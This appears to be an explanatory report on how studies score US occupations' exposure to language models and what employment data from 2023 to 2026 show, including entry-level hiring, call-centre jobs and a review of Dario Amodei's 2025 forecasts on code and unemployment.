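Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores that many later studies use. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each one without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would also take extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks:

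Exposure = (A + 0.5 × B) / N

Here A is the number of tasks that score 1, B is the number that score 0.5, and N is the total. If a model alone could halve the time for 4 of an occupation's 20 tasks, and 10 others would need extra software, the occupation's exposure is (4 + 5) / 20, or 0.45. In the actual scores, tasks that O*NET marks as core count double.

The researchers and a group of people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the tasks, and GPT-4 labelled them separately. About 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on counting tasks that need extra software as half exposed. It would be 3 per cent if those tasks counted for nothing and 49 per cent if they counted in full.

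The scores by Eloundou and colleagues have much in common with those of the 2010s. They also relied on O*NET descriptions and on raters who knew the technology better than the jobs. Most of the human raters did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and barbers came out as fairly exposed. Like the earlier scores, these measure what is technically feasible, without giving a date or allowing for cost or regulation.

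Frey and Osborne had extrapolated from 70 hand-labelled occupations, but Eloundou and colleagues scored individual tasks across the whole economy. They also asked whether AI would save workers time, not whether it could replace them, so a high score is consistent with workers becoming more productive as well as with their losing their jobs. In their results, well-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to language models, whereas Frey and Osborne had put few managers and professionals at high risk.

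### Different models give different scores

Using GPT-4 as a rater made it easy to score thousands of tasks, and other researchers copied the method. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the scoring using newer models with the same scoring rules and task descriptions. Depending on the model, between 14 and 51 per cent of the average job's tasks were rated as exposed, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The share of occupations rated at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 per cent. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Both models date from 2025, so progress in AI cannot explain that disagreement.

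The choice of rater can also change a study's conclusion. Yin and colleagues found that employment fell significantly in more exposed counties when they used one AI model's scores, but when they used another's, they found a small rise that could have been due to chance. Results based on a single model's scores may therefore reflect a quirk of that model.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, writing for Anthropic, tried to rely less on opinion by adding records of how people use Claude. Their measure, observed exposure, starts with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues thought feasible. It counts a task as covered if people use Claude for it at work often enough. Uses that fully automate the task get full weight, and uses in which a person works with the model get half. Tasks that take up more of the working day also count for more.

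In computing and mathematical occupations, 94 per cent of tasks were feasible but only 33 per cent were covered. Outside computing, a language model could in theory speed up tasks such as authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for this. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage.

The 33 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of computing work that AI does. A task can pass the threshold even if most of the people who do it never use Claude, which makes the figure too high, but it also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT, Copilot and other rivals.

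Anthropic is measuring the use of a product it sells. High coverage advertises Claude, and a finding that it has eliminated few jobs may reassure politicians. There is no sign that Massenkoff and McCrory distorted their results, and outside researchers have rebuilt the measure. But they found that Claude's users are very unlike the workforce, which is a serious problem for the measure. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use, but only 3.4 per cent of US jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 per cent of jobs and account for 0.7 per cent of conversations.

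When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the link between their version of the measure and employment shrank by 93 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more typical, the link shrank by 42 per cent and remained statistically significant. The relation Massenkoff and McCrory found between observed exposure and BLS projections weakened by nearly half. Usage records are therefore better evidence of which workers have adopted AI than of which workers are at risk of losing their jobs.

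### Clerical jobs fell while professional jobs grew

The economist Gad Levanon compared AI exposure scores with BLS's employer survey, whose 2025 figures came out in May 2026. He estimated each occupation's yearly employment growth in 2015–19 and 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic. He then removed the part due to growth or decline in the industries where its workers are employed. In the table, zero means that an occupation grew as fast as the average job.

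| Occupation or group | 2015–19, per year | 2023–25, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

If exposure led to job losses, the more exposed occupations should have grown more slowly. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, the correlation between Eloundou's scores and growth was +0.05. The correlation was +0.28 for an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which ranks managers and lawyers among the most exposed. Levanon concludes that the scores are "broken" as measures of displacement.

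The test covers only 29 groups, too few to support such a strong verdict. If the groups are treated as a random sample, a correlation of +0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to +0.4. Levanon also compared white-collar groups only with each other, so the scores may still distinguish office work from manual work. But the reversal in clerical employment is large, and the scores did not single it out.

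Levanon argues that AI threatens jobs whose output an employer can specify and check. If software takes over most of a records clerk's tasks, little of the job remains, while a manager who loses as many tasks still has to make decisions and answer for them. He came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and some occupations fit it badly. Employment of general office clerks hardly declined, and employment of secretaries went from falling 2.5 per cent a year to growing 0.9 per cent. The explanation does lead to a testable forecast, though. He expects employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists to start falling within two to three years.

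### Workers aged 22 to 25

Totals for a whole occupation can hide what is happening to new entrants. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's GPT-4 scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is:

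1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with young people's employment in less exposed occupations. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers lose or leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas widespread layoffs would have raised it. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, not in those where they use it as an assistant.

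Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the change barely affects the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. This helps explain how Eloundou's scores could identify a problem for the young and still be unrelated to growth in Levanon's data, which combine all ages.

Anthropic found a weaker sign of the same thing in the Current Population Survey. Each month about 2 per cent of young workers started a job in an occupation with no observed exposure to AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. There was no such drop among workers over 25.

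### Interest rates, education and other explanations

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, as language models were spreading. Higher rates can lead firms to stop hiring, often affecting junior workers first, so rates might explain the fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to this argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). They accepted that rates affect total employment but doubted that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

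Their later estimates support them on this point. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Allowing for | Gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
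| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Controlling for education halves it, and with all three factors included, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The market for young graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the codified knowledge that people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data are not sufficient to tell which explanation is right.

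There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though by November 2022 they were back to about the same relative position as before. The gap is also larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. But AI is a plausible cause of part of it, because the gap affects only young workers, and mainly where people use AI to automate work.

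### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with those in unexposed ones. Its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. But the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so people who have never had a job are missing from the comparison. Others may stay at university or stop looking for work, and so not be counted as unemployed. A fall in entry-level hiring could therefore leave this measure almost unchanged.

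McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative worsening (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). The national unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in June. McCrory also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

Jobs that AI automates should make up a shrinking share of the total, so researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab looked for a change in the mix of occupations. In October 2025, they reported that the labour market had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. ADP's records, which run ten months longer, also show no widespread job losses.

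Both results count against claims that AI has already eliminated jobs on a large scale. They are weak evidence about individual occupations. The customer service jobs lost in the year to May 2025, for example, amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of all US jobs.

### Call centres

Among large occupations, customer service is the one where AI has most likely begun to displace people. The occupation grew in the 2010s but was declining steeply by 2023–25. It is also the second most exposed to AI on Anthropic's measure, and businesses increasingly connect Claude directly to the software that handles the occupation's main tasks.

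As Hinton has argued, demand for customer service is probably less elastic than demand for radiology. Few customers will contact their bank more often because a call costs the bank less, so most of the labour a chatbot saves is likely to result in job losses.

The evidence does not show how much of the decline is due to language models. Customers were already moving to websites and apps, and firms were moving calls abroad. Levanon acknowledges that his method cannot rule out offshoring or date the change to the arrival of generative AI. A reader of his essay objected that companies had hired too many service and office staff in 2020–22 and would have corrected this with or without AI. The occupational count also includes people who help customers in person, so it only roughly measures call-centre employment. But AI has probably contributed, given how long the decline has lasted and how well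 suited the occupation is to the technology.

### What Dario Amodei forecast in 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts of these years. On 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

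On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent in the next one to five years. The wording is Axios's paraphrase, and "could" gives no probability. In the March talk, he had attached a probability to a forecast of AI's capabilities, saying he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

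| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open, far from half so far |
| Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open, 4.2% in June 2026 |

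### The share of code that AI writes

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that the first code forecast had not come true across the industry when its six months ended. Amodei replied that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. His original forecast had no such restriction. The claim was generous even for Anthropic, because a spokesperson put the company-wide share of code written by AI at 70 to 90 per cent in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported a study that found AI had written about 29 per cent of recent Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products,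 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

Other companies were further from "essentially all" after the March 2026 deadline. Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains in which the share was 47 per cent. Nobody measures all the code that programmers write worldwide, but no broad estimate comes close to 90 per cent.

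Amodei was right about the direction, and his timing may prove to be off by only about two years. AI agents started over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). At that pace the share would pass 90 per cent in late 2027. Amodei has since made the narrower claim that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*), which the figures from Anthropic and Google support.

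The code forecast was about capability and adoption, so whether it came true is little evidence about programmers' jobs. Amodei himself has argued that a company may need just as many engineers when AI writes 90 per cent of its code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not carry over fully to software output or employment. With agents, one reason was that people took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. In Levanon's data, the number of programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, fell in 2023–25, while the number of software developers, who also design software, grew by about 2 per cent a year.

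### Entry-level jobs and unemployment

Amodei's job forecasts run until May 2030, and only the earliest date in their range has passed. The predicted loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs will be hard to check even in 2030, because no official series counts such jobs. The closest substitute is the shortfall in ADP's data for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. It grew by 4 percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at the same pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030. It would have to grow considerably faster for the forecast to come true.

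Unemployment forecasts are easy to check. A rise from 4.2 to 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, would put roughly 10 million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million, an increase comparable to that of the 2007–09 recession. Anthropic calculated that unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 per cent if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job. Even 10 per cent would thus require about two-thirds of those workers to lose their jobs and not find others.

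Amodei's account of how AI would affect jobs has also changed. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Amodei suggested automating 90 per cent of a job could make workers about ten times as productive at the rest. A month later, Amodei said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Only the first view is compatible with stable employment. McCrory's forecast that AI will not noticeably raise unemployment runs to July 2027, almost three years before the last date in Amodei's forecast, and both could still prove right.
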